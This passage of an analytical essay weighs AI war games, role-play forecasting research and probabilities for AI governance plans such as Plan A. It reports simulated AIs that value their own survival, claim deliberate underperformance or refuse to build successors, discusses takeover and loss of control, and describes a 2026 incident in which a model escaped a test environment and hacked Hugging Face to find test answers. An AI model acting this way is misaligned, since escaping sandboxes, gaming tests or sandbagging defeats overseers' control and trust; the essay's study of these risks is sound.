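3. Each organisation chooses some public actions and some secret ones. Alphabet has five units of "talent". It announces that two will work on safety, and secretly puts the other three into a more advanced technology.
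4. The players roll one die for each unit of talent. If a five or a six counts as a success and one success is enough, the secret project has a 1 − (2/3)^3 chance, or about 70 per cent.
5. The facilitator works out the results and adjusts "world chaos", a measure of global instability. Alphabet's players learn in private that their project succeeded, while everyone else hears only the public news.

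In the next turn, the American president negotiates without knowing what Alphabet has built. Tencent's players may suspect something and use their turn for espionage. Only the facilitator knows the whole story, whereas someone writing a scenario knows everything and has to imagine each character's ignorance.

A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and the players judge how well they met their characters' goals. They also say where they disagree with the facilitator's rulings. For instance, a player who knows how export controls work can point out that a ruling about them was wrong.

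In one free-form game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the story, unemployment had reached 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of a basic income and other social services. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Newspapers reported that AGI existed, and their sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. The game stopped before anyone learned whether the AGI was safe, so the ending may not be as positive as it looks.

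### Intelligence Rising

When Avin and colleagues wrote their design paper, they had tested the game at more than 30 events of 3 to 70 participants. The free-form games were too varied to compare, so the paper's findings come mostly from a small number of structured ones. In these, agreements on AI safety and on some destabilising uses of AI helped everyone and were often necessary for a good outcome. Players reached such agreements more easily if they were inclined to cooperate, started early or recognised a common threat, such as a major accident. They sometimes forgave earlier spying and sabotage once they saw that they needed one another.

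Yet in almost all the games, players kept investing as much as they could in more advanced AI, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had already caused trouble. The game's design may be partly responsible, because a chart of technologies to unlock encourages players to unlock them. But real companies have strong reasons to do the same, so the finding is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the design.

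A later review by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over several years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports its conclusions. In the games, technology companies generally end up in a race, and they stress safety when talking to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying the most transformative systems. The game's developers told Axios that they had grown more worried about this over time. Misinformation and bias cause trouble well before such systems arrive.

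An official who relied on company briefings in these games would often have been misled, which supports Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research. The design paper and the conclusions in Axios describe recurring patterns, but the design paper doesn't count how many games ended in cooperation, central control, a plural balance or disaster. The two sources show that play can go in very different directions, but not how likely each one is.

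### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project had run its war game more than 30 times by the time it published the *AI 2027* website. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI better than any human programmer, China has stolen a copy, and both countries are using the AI to speed up their research.

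In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, including a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on. Dice rolls at the start determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

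Hidden values lead to misunderstandings that an author, who knows the truth, might not think of. In one game, the American AI was aligned, but the other American players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it told them it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. Gatlen, in criticising *AI 2027*, expected a misaligned AI to reason this way about its successor.

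Most runs end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments don't pay attention and the leading company ends up with the power, a control-heavy ending. The AI follows human intentions in some runs and not in others. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The AI Futures Project gives no figures for any of these endings. Its summary doesn't mention a lasting pluralistic balance of power, though a summary this short could easily leave out a rare result.

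A participant in two later versions reported opposite results. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American president was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be. The president led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership had those qualities, the other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily. America had more compute and was not very worried about losing control of AI, so China had little to offer it. China could not even get trading partners such as Brazil to back its proposal.

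Two games are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo thought China's players could have bargained more boldly. They also had little time, since play began about nine months before superintelligence. Still, the comparison suggests it matters which country is worried, because only the country in the lead can offer its rival a share of the lead. That supports the design of Plan A. It doesn't support the claim that an American president would adopt the plan, because the organisers assumed that.

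"Optimal China" also shows that power can be concentrated even when there are many independent actors. The game had thousands or millions of AIs with different aims, but the five largest groups held about 90 per cent of the compute, money and access to powerful people. The rest could cause trouble or raise the alarm, but they had little power. One group started with about 20 per cent of all the AIs and at one point had more than half.

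At one stage, missiles destroyed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important because their output became a larger share of what remained. For example, if the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds three a month, a month's production is 3 per cent of the total. After 80 units are destroyed, it is 15 per cent. A deal that relies on destroying data centres therefore has to control chip factories as well, as Plan A tries to do.

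### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of games about advanced AI. The players usually face an emergency that has already begun. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario combines an acute threat to American security or the economy with a sign that AI is about to transform the world. Someone playing the National Security Adviser leads the discussion.

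*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such crisis. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president, and had to recommend a response. RAND has also run these exercises in Europe with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members.

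These players all belong to one government, so the exercise tests whether officials can understand a crisis and agree on what to do, but not whether a rival would accept their decision. The game also ends with advice rather than a new state of the world, so its result can't be classed as cooperation, central control, a plural balance or disaster.

The reports turn the discussions into lists of things a government should prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, early warning of biological threats and stronger intelligence work, along with playbooks for using these capabilities. Girven, a co-author, says the series aims for preparedness rather than prediction, and counts the players' moments of hesitation among its data. Similar games could measure how long officials take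 to agree that a doubtful treaty breach is real, a number that Plan A needs.

| Programme | Runs | Players | Where play stops | What is known about endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 in the later review | Usually four teams | Typically when transformative AI arrives | Recurring patterns |
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | 8–14 | Usually at superintelligence | "Most", "sometimes" and "a few" |
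| RAND | Hundreds, including four of Robot Insurgency | One government's senior officials | At a recommendation | The format produces none |

Even a careful count of endings would need many games. If an ending has a 10 per cent chance in each game, it will be missing from a set of four games about 66 per cent of the time (0.9^4), and from a set of 30 about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). These figures assume that the games are independent, but one team's games share a starting point, rules and often a facilitator, so 30 of them provide less evidence than 30 independent games would.

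### Do role-players predict real decisions?

In the late 1990s, a New Zealand electricity company asked its executives to play the rival firms in a new wholesale market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later said that the exercise had predicted the future. Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, then tests role-playing on six real conflicts that most people would not recognise.

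Everyone received the same description of a conflict and the same list of possible decisions, one of which the parties had taken. In the first group, 290 people simply judged which decision was most likely. In the second, 21 specialists in game theory made forecasts. In the third, 933 people, mostly students, split into small groups, played the people involved and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The table compares the percentage of correct forecasts with the result of random guessing.

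| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company and its customers | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
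| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-players made half as many errors as people using unaided judgement (36 per cent against 72). *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary on the research, describes an improvement this large as rare in forecasting studies. The game theorists did best only on the drug company case, in which the customers were absent and the board pursued its own interests, the kind of behaviour game theory usually assumes. Experience did not make the game theorists more accurate, as those with more than ten years in the field were right 33 per cent of the time and those with fewer than five were right 39 per cent.

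*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, because the earlier selection might have been unfair to them. Across eight conflicts, role-players were right 62 per cent of the time, game theorists 31 per cent and students using their own judgement 32 per cent. In related research, forecasters who systematically compared each conflict with similar past cases were right 45 per cent of the time.

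A scenario writer who only imagines each side's point of view is unlikely to get the same benefit. Green, in *Role Thinking*, tested this approach on nine conflicts, collecting 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduates. Avin and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that experts and novices alike forecast very badly when they only imagine themselves in the other person's position. People did much better when they played the roles and interacted with one another. A lone author has to work out how several people with different goals will react to each other, which is too hard for one person.

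But the experiments were much easier than forecasting the future of AI. Each involved a few parties, one decision and a short list of options that included the right answer. Players in an AI game have to think of the options themselves, and the story depends on many decisions. If an ending depends on five independent decisions and role-players predict each with 64 per cent accuracy, they will get all five right about 11 per cent of the time (0.64^5). People using unaided judgement, with 28 per cent accuracy, would get all five right about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.28^5).

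### Who plays and who decides the results

Careful casting made little difference in Green's experiments. In eight of the steel company groups, volunteers who called themselves natural leaders played the chairman, and people good with numbers played the finance director or chief planner. Five of these eight groups matched the real outcome, compared with five of the other nine. Two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators played the nurses' dispute for an hour and a half without reaching agreement. When asked what would have happened next, both groups chose the real outcome.

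AI games probably depend more on who plays. Avin and colleagues found that most people have some idea of what an American president wants, but far fewer know what the head of an AI laboratory cares about. They also found that cooperative players reach agreements more easily. If the organisers invite a dozen people who already fear superintelligence, a treaty in the game may reflect the choice of players more than how the American and Chinese governments would act.

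Players' roles also affect their judgement. In one experiment that Green describes, two groups read identical papers about a legal dispute, one acting for the complainant and the other for the defendant, and gave different estimates of a fair settlement. Real officials have the same bias, so it makes a game more realistic, but a player's sincere belief that an outcome is fair is weak evidence that it is. Organisers can run the game again with the players on opposite sides to see which results stay the same.

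The facilitator has even more influence. In the free-form version of Intelligence Rising, results depended heavily on the facilitator's ideas about how the world works. A treaty, for example, will succeed if the facilitator thinks hidden data centres are easy to find and fail otherwise. A player in an AI Futures Project game complained that the person running it had time only for quick, improvised rulings on the players' inventive plans. Fixed rules make games more consistent, but they build in the designers' assumptions. If four of a die's six faces give the AI bad values, two-thirds of games will start with a misaligned AI whatever the players do.

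Green's results therefore give much more reason to trust the players' decisions in an AI war game than the facilitator's rulings. In those experiments, the players settled the outcome among themselves, without anyone ruling on it. The results are good evidence on questions such as whether a president will accept a treaty after an hour of argument, but they offer no support for a facilitator's ruling that an alignment method works or that inspectors find a hidden chip factory.

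### Language models as players

Language models can play war games more often than a dozen busy experts can meet. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes an experimental platform that uses language models to play such games. IQT, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built the platform. A joint team used it to support games in which intelligence officers tried out AI assistants in simulated future work, where mistakes would do no harm.

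Using a language model to play out AI scenarios makes it possible to run the same game many times. If half of 1,000 games end in a treaty, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. But the result would only show how often this model signs treaties under these rules. If the model is more aggressive or more accommodating than a real cabinet, extra runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias. Having one model play both Washington and Beijing also gives both sides the same knowledge and habits, so the game loses the variety of thinking among players that is one of its main advantages.

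Human accuracy in role play does not guarantee that models will be accurate. Giving models the six conflicts and comparing their results with the students' may not be a fair test, because Green put the descriptions online and the research paper reports what really happened, so both may be in a model's training data. A fair comparison needs conflicts that ended after the model's training, with people and models choosing from the same list of decisions.

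Language models might still be useful for playing the AI. Adler pointed out that a human playing a superintelligence will make worse plans than a real superintelligence would. A language model has the same limitation, but it could control many copies of the AI at once, which one person cannot do.

### What games can and cannot add to a written scenario

| | Written scenario | War game |
|---|---|---|
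| Who chooses | One author or team, for every side | Different people for different sides |
| Paths | One story, or a few branches | A new path in every run |
| Assumptions | In the text and notes, though the author may miss some | In the rules, the dice, the rulings and the players' heads |
| Checking | Anyone can reread it and dispute a step | Hard for anyone who was not there |
| Period | Can cover decades | Usually a few years, up to 16 in Intelligence Rising |

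An author who needs China to sign a treaty can write that China signs. In a game, the player whose task is to do well for China can refuse, ask for more, or sign and then look for a loophole. That player benefits from finding a loophole that an author may overlook because it would spoil the story. The AI Futures Project therefore considers the stories from its exercise "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that the players have mostly taken the moves that serve their roles. They have only minutes to find those moves, so the word "roughly" matters.

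This protection extends only to roles that somebody plays. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game takes the perspective of powerful actors and leaves out marginalised people. Without a player for Canada, nobody objects when China builds its data centres there. Without players for the workers who lose their jobs, nobody can refuse the income the president offers them. A game can therefore test assumptions about who controls AI much more rigorously than assumptions about who benefits from it.

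Written scenarios are easier to check than games. A critic can dispute a specific sentence of *AI 2040*, as many have, but the record of a game may be a few paragraphs from somebody who was there. At least one AI Futures Project game took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets players report what happened but not who did it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a surprising decision came from a former diplomat or from someone who had never thought about diplomacy.

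Games are worst at showing whether a good world would last. The free-form version of Intelligence Rising had four to eight turns of one or two years each, so it covered 4 to 16 years in total. A four-hour session of Adler's game would fit at most eight half-hour rounds, or about two years if each round covers three months. For eight rounds to span 2030 to 2060, each would have to cover almost four years. Slow changes, such as officials gradually deferring to AI or a country adding a few hidden chips each year, would mostly happen between turns, where the facilitator makes them up.

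The end of a game also distorts decisions. A president who breaks a treaty in the last turn faces no retaliation, because there is no next turn. If a treaty holds until the end, we know only that it lasted as long as the game. The same person also usually plays the president throughout, so the treaty doesn't have to survive a successor who dislikes it. Avin and colleagues admit that they sped up technological progress partly to make the game more dramatic, and they tell players this in the debrief.

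Designers could study the treaty's durability directly by starting the game later. Suppose it opens in 2045, when the treaty is 15 years old and none of the leaders who signed it is still in office. One player has promised voters lower energy prices, another has received an ambiguous report of cheating, and nobody remembers a serious AI accident. Six rounds covering six months each would show whether the players keep the deal. The designers would still have to invent the history up to 2045, and could do that well with a written scenario.

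### Combining the two

The AI Futures Project already uses both war games and written scenarios. It drew on its exercises to write *AI 2027*, and its games now start from a date in that scenario. It has also played a version resembling Plan A. Players can thus find weaknesses in a draft, and a finished story gives later players a detailed world to act in. The group compares a written AI plan to a general's plan that specifies which army takes which city by which date. An opponent can work out how to defeat such a plan, but not a vague promise to advance on the capital.

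Games that begin with a stolen AI and a close race will often have endings that resemble *AI 2027*, because they share its premises. These endings help show what follows from those premises, but they are not evidence that the premises are true. Games run by a separate team, starting with a wider American lead or no theft, would provide a more independent test.

To test a hopeful branch, its author can stop the story at the branch point and give the situation to several groups of players. The groups should include people who dislike the plan. After each game, someone records the answers to the four questions about power, based on the game's final state. The organisers then change one premise and run the games again, as "Optimal China" roughly did with the first version.

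In the invented example of the regulator who must decide whether to stop a company from using its deceptive AI, players can explore whether Beijing would wait, whether the company would obey a stop order, and whether Washington would back down before the repair was finished. But playing the game can't show whether the repair would really take six months rather than three, so that estimate has to come from other evidence.

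## How likely the conditions for each ending are

War games can show what players do once a deal or a race is under way, but not how likely either is to start. Plan A puts percentages on its own proposal. Past arms treaties and government projects, along with the events of 2026, help show whether those percentages are reasonable.

### What Plan A's authors expect

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Friedman cites a lower range, 3 to 15 per cent, for the individual authors. The first range may be higher because a weaker deal could count as "something like" Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, writes in a comment that Zvi quotes that the plan "isn't likely to happen", though he thinks even a partial or lower-quality version would be worth having.

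Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three parts of Plan A look unlikely: a major deal with China, keeping companies well below their top speed, and publishing all AI research. He thought the last was probably the least likely. If the plan needs all three, and each is equally likely once the earlier ones are in place, a 5 per cent chance of the whole plan implies about 37 per cent for each part (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05), and a 20 per cent chance implies about 58 per cent. If each part has only a 20 per cent chance, the whole plan has a chance below 1 per cent.

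The estimates changed within a month of publication. In July 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. On 3 August Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said that Kokotajlo had since raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for Plan D, the full-speed race, from 30 to 20. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. The other seven points went to other responses, such as a slightly slower race or a shutdown.

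Going from 15 to 18 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.24. Kokotajlo therefore treated the news as only slightly more likely in a world heading for Plan A than in one that isn't. The change is small for an incident he called more egregious than anything he had expected by 2026, and it is a useful standard for judging lesser events.

The figure for Plan D is also lower than the group's public warnings might suggest. Larsen told Axios in July that the world was "currently on track" for a frightening status quo, yet by August Kokotajlo apparently put the chance of an all-out race at 20 per cent. But these are probabilities of American policies, and a policy can lead to several endings. Under Plan D, one company might end up in charge, or several might, or the AIs might take over.

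The timing makes adoption harder. The story's deal comes in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. This is one reason he now wants America to regulate its own companies first.

Kokotajlo doesn't think people in Washington can settle what is feasible. He says they know what is possible today but are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few years of rapid change. Zvi points to COVID, when governments closed most public life and handed out trillions in cash, though they had considered neither a few months earlier. This is a good reason not to give Plan A zero probability, but a crisis makes other drastic policies possible too. A frightened president might nationalise the AI companies or attack Chinese data centres instead of negotiating.

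### How long a deal might last

Friedman reports that the authors' own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6.3 per cent a year if the annual risk is constant (1 − 0.52^(1/10)). The chance that governments both adopt the agreement and keep it in good order for ten years is roughly 2 to 8 per cent, found by multiplying the 3 to 15 per cent chance of adoption by the 52 per cent chance of survival. If the chance of adoption is 5 to 20 per cent, the result is about 3 to 10 per cent.

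This calculation assumes that all versions of the deal are equally durable. A weaker version may be easier both to sign and to abandon, so higher estimates of adoption should be paired with lower estimates of survival. The calculation also assumes that the risk of collapse is the same every year, although a new agreement between two distrustful governments could well be most fragile at the start. If the risk were 12 per cent a year for the first three years, it would have to fall to just under 4 per cent a year afterwards for the ten-year risk to stay at 48 per cent. A deal that lasted three years would then have a 76 per cent chance of lasting the other seven, compared with 63 per cent at a constant rate.

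Changes of government could sharply raise the risk in particular years. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of about ten war games that began with a deal like Plan A, things went wrong after years of restraint, for example when a new administration relaxed it.

A broken deal may not end in catastrophe, and the authors' figures depend heavily on how often it does. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent if governments adopt Plan A. He also thinks that under present race conditions, people would more likely than not lose control of their AIs. If half of the broken deals ended in catastrophe through such a loss of control, they alone would contribute 24 percentage points (0.48 × 0.5), which is more than his 15 per cent total.

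The figures are compatible if many of the impaired deals still partly work, or if governments actually destroy the new data centres when a deal fails. Kokotajlo also expects several years of open research to leave the world better prepared for a renewed race. Someone who doubts all of this should put the risk under Plan A well above 15 per cent.

The deal can also end badly even if both governments keep every promise. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, probably in the early years, when they have the least experience. The 2 to 8 per cent therefore includes some bad endings.

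### What arms control suggests

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal and the START treaties, which capped American and Russian nuclear weapons, as precedents for the collapse of an AI deal. The last START treaty, New START, broke down in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. Two other agreements with Moscow, the ABM Treaty on missile defences and the INF Treaty banning a whole class of missiles, lasted longer.

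| Agreement | Took effect | Years until it ended or a party pulled out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 30 | The US withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | 31 | The US withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994 | 15 | It ran its full term |
| New START | 2011 | 12 | Russia suspended it |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | 2 | The US withdrew |

Alexander's three examples include two breakdowns in 29 years, or about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, a breakdown within ten years is about as likely as not, which is very close to the authors' estimate of 48 per cent. Adding the other two treaties gives four breakdowns in 90 years, or about 4.4 per cent a year and 36 per cent over ten years. The sample is so small that, even with all five treaties, a standard 95 per cent interval for the ten-year risk runs from about 11 to 68 per cent. The record is therefore consistent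 with the authors' estimate, but also with much higher or lower ones.

An AI deal would also face strains that these treaties did not. Missiles improve slowly, but Plan A has to hold while economies double every year and the most important technology keeps changing.

The table leaves out agreements that never took effect, such as the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

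Plan A deals with part of that problem by exposing both countries' new data centres to destruction at the same time. But America would still have ten times as much compute in cold storage as China, and Chinese leaders might view that reserve much as Soviet leaders viewed the American bombs.

Nuclear non-proliferation offers a partial precedent, because the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. Kokotajlo accepted that likeness in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox but stressed two differences. Superintelligence might turn on the country that owns it, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. It might also allow a president to become a dictator at home, which nuclear weapons could hardly do. These are good reasons for a country to want a deal, but they are less persuasive to a leader who doesn't believe that AI is hard to control, and a leader who would like to be a dictator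 might see the chance of becoming one as a reason to refuse.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes the Chinese government as extremely sceptical of arms control, with a poor record of keeping its commitments. Leading Chinese military strategists have written that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages, and that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Plan A addresses the concern about protecting advantages better than most arms treaties would, because it lets China catch up.

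Friedman doubts that fear of AI would be enough. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. He also thinks that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own leverage over the technology, would each demand something for taking part. He would start with small, reversible steps such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Arms control more commonly proceeds this way, and these steps could begin sooner, but they may be too slow if Kokotajlo is right about 2028.

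### One national project, or many developers

A control-heavy ending often starts with a government taking charge of AI development. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* offers a starting point for estimating how likely that is. Its researchers gave workshop participants a list of 35 past American innovations, grouped into five classes, and showed what share of each class the government had led.

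| Class of innovation | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five classes, so the estimate depends mostly on which class one chooses for comparison. The lower figures seem the better guide for now, because private companies already have the chips, the researchers and the money. That could change if a crisis made AI look more like a weapons programme.

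Most of the government-led projects were consortia or contracts with private firms, which fall far short of a forced merger like the one in *AI 2027*. Counting every government-led project as a step towards the control-heavy ending would therefore exaggerate how likely that ending is.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, lists the prediction as undecided, because national security agencies have become more involved but no such project exists.

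According to the scorecard, Aschenbrenner was also wrong to predict that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed models and cost a fraction as much. This is some of the best evidence for a pluralistic ending, which requires that followers can catch up before a leader makes its advantage permanent.

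The small gap between leading AI developers in 2026 is weak evidence for a pluralistic ending, because a lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady but a great deal during an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, yet it predicts an extreme concentration of power. A small gap is consistent with both endings, and which one follows will depend on how fast progress is once AI takes over the research.

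Neither these percentages nor the forecasting questions based on Foresight's two pathways give a probability for a pluralistic ending. A useful estimate would break the ending into its conditions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington leaves the AI companies separate. If it does, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that developers in at least two countries are close to the frontier when AI research is automated, and then a 40 per cent chance that none of them pulls away. The pluralistic ending would then have a 12 per cent chance, similar to the authors' estimates for Plan A. Forecasters could put dates and thresholds on all three conditions and replace the invented numbers with real estimates.

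A pluralistic ending also needs society to manage a technology that many people hold, and there are some encouraging precedents. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, yet only nine have nuclear weapons, partly because making bomb fuel takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can watch. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, almost every country stopped making the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. When emissions of one banned gas rose again, scientists detected the rise from measurements of the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

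In both cases cheating left detectable evidence, and under the ozone treaty industry could also switch to substitutes. Cheating with a large data centre would also be detectable, but cheating with a downloaded model would not. Running the model leaves no trace in the atmosphere, anyone can copy it, and the copies cannot be recalled. These precedents therefore favour a plural world with controls on hardware over one that relies only on good defences.

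### How well *AI 2027* has done

These estimates deserve more trust if their authors' earlier forecasts were accurate. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, their own assessment from February 2026, puts AI progress in 2025 at between 58 and 66 per cent of the pace in the scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but the authors considered that a worse measure.

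One of the scenario's clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults. In the scenario, AI scored 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project found actual progress surprisingly slow. If AI kept to 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

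Part of the shortfall may come from a bad starting point. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers, because METR had not yet released a study that found AI was slowing them down. The AI Futures Project later argued that by late 2025 AI was giving about as much help as the group had believed it gave at the start of the year. If so, AI's usefulness grew a good deal during 2025, and a grade based only on its level at the end of the year hides this growth. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast's pace, but the forecast was still wrong about how useful AI was when it was published.

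Other technical predictions have done better. Alexander credits the scenario with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would spread in early 2026. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing faster than exponentially, as he had controversially predicted, although the test had become too easy to measure this well. The scenario was too mild in one respect, since no AI in its 2026 does anything as serious as the Hugging Face hack.

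Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median date was 2027 when he started writing *AI 2027*, 2028 by publication and 2030 towards the end of 2025, before it returned to about 2028. An estimate that shifts by two years in well under a year should carry wide margins, as Kokotajlo says himself. Each shift also changes the estimated time left to negotiate a treaty.

The record on political predictions is much thinner. In *AI 2027* the leading company wins over the White House. Kokotajlo says the Trump administration has instead fought with Anthropic and been more willing to restrain AI companies than he expected. He now considers governance better than he expected and alignment somewhat worse, the reverse of his view a year or two earlier. Alexander gives the scenario some credit for predicting something like the government's dispute with Anthropic over its Fable model. The scenario's political predictions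 were probably too vague to grade, since two of its writers read the same events so differently.

The political events that decide the ending, such as the committee's vote and the merger of the AI companies, are set in late 2027 or after, so nobody can check those predictions yet. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in forecasting AI progress in 2025, according to Zvi. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed to track whether AI research is on course to automate itself. Skill at predicting benchmarks is only partly relevant to political events, so it supports the authors' dates more than their estimate that two governments will sign a deal and keep it.

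Critics also dispute the forecast's remaining predictions. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes, argues that returns in AI diminish so steeply that an explosion driven by software alone is improbable. The results for 2025 can't refute him, because people still did most of the research then. If he is right, a pluralistic ending is more likely and the case for Plan A is much weaker.

### What happened in 2026

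After *AI 2040* came out in July, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found this very encouraging, since the companies had until recently been promising what amounted to Plan D.

The letter is modest evidence against an unrestrained race. It is weaker evidence for Plan A, because a president could use the power it supports to slow American companies by a few months and still try to beat China. The companies also gave up little by supporting a power that the government didn't yet have. Giving up a training run would have been much stronger evidence.

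The conflict between the Trump administration and Anthropic shows that a government can still restrain a leading AI company. Zvi adds that the White House response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model slowed some things down and would have seemed fantastical a few months earlier. Every ending with an enforced limit needs a government that can do this. But Washington could use the same power to seize the companies, so these events make some kind of state control more likely without showing whether that control would be shared with China. They also resolve only part of Friedman's doubt about American capacity, because restraining one company is far easier than moving a whole industry into inspected data centres.

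Diplomacy has advanced a little. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The statement was brief and non-binding, but China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that 15 years of talks on other shared problems had produced even less. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States and China launched a dialogue on AI risks.

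*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the dialogue remain a modest exchange of technical advice. It would keep export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, although Plan A would require the two countries to settle much of this. Others in the American debate oppose even the first steps, as the title *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) shows. The talks slightly raise the chance of some agreement on AI, but one as broad as Plan A is still a long way off.

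Outside scrutiny of the companies has also grown, but on the companies' terms. In early August METR and Redwood Research were preparing independent reports on the Hugging Face hack, but Frazier pointed out that nobody knew how much detail they would contain. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI was releasing information a little at a time. Under Plan A, outside scientists could have examined the whole incident at once. Reports by invited evaluators are a small step towards that level of access, and they would be just as useful to a single national project checking its own systems.

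Some of the year's events may favour a complete halt (Plan S) over Plan A. In a LessWrong discussion, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a commenter argued that the momentum of recent weeks favoured Plan S much more. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to demand a shutdown, and told 80,000 Hours that he might support one himself if it were more feasible and more stable than Plan A.

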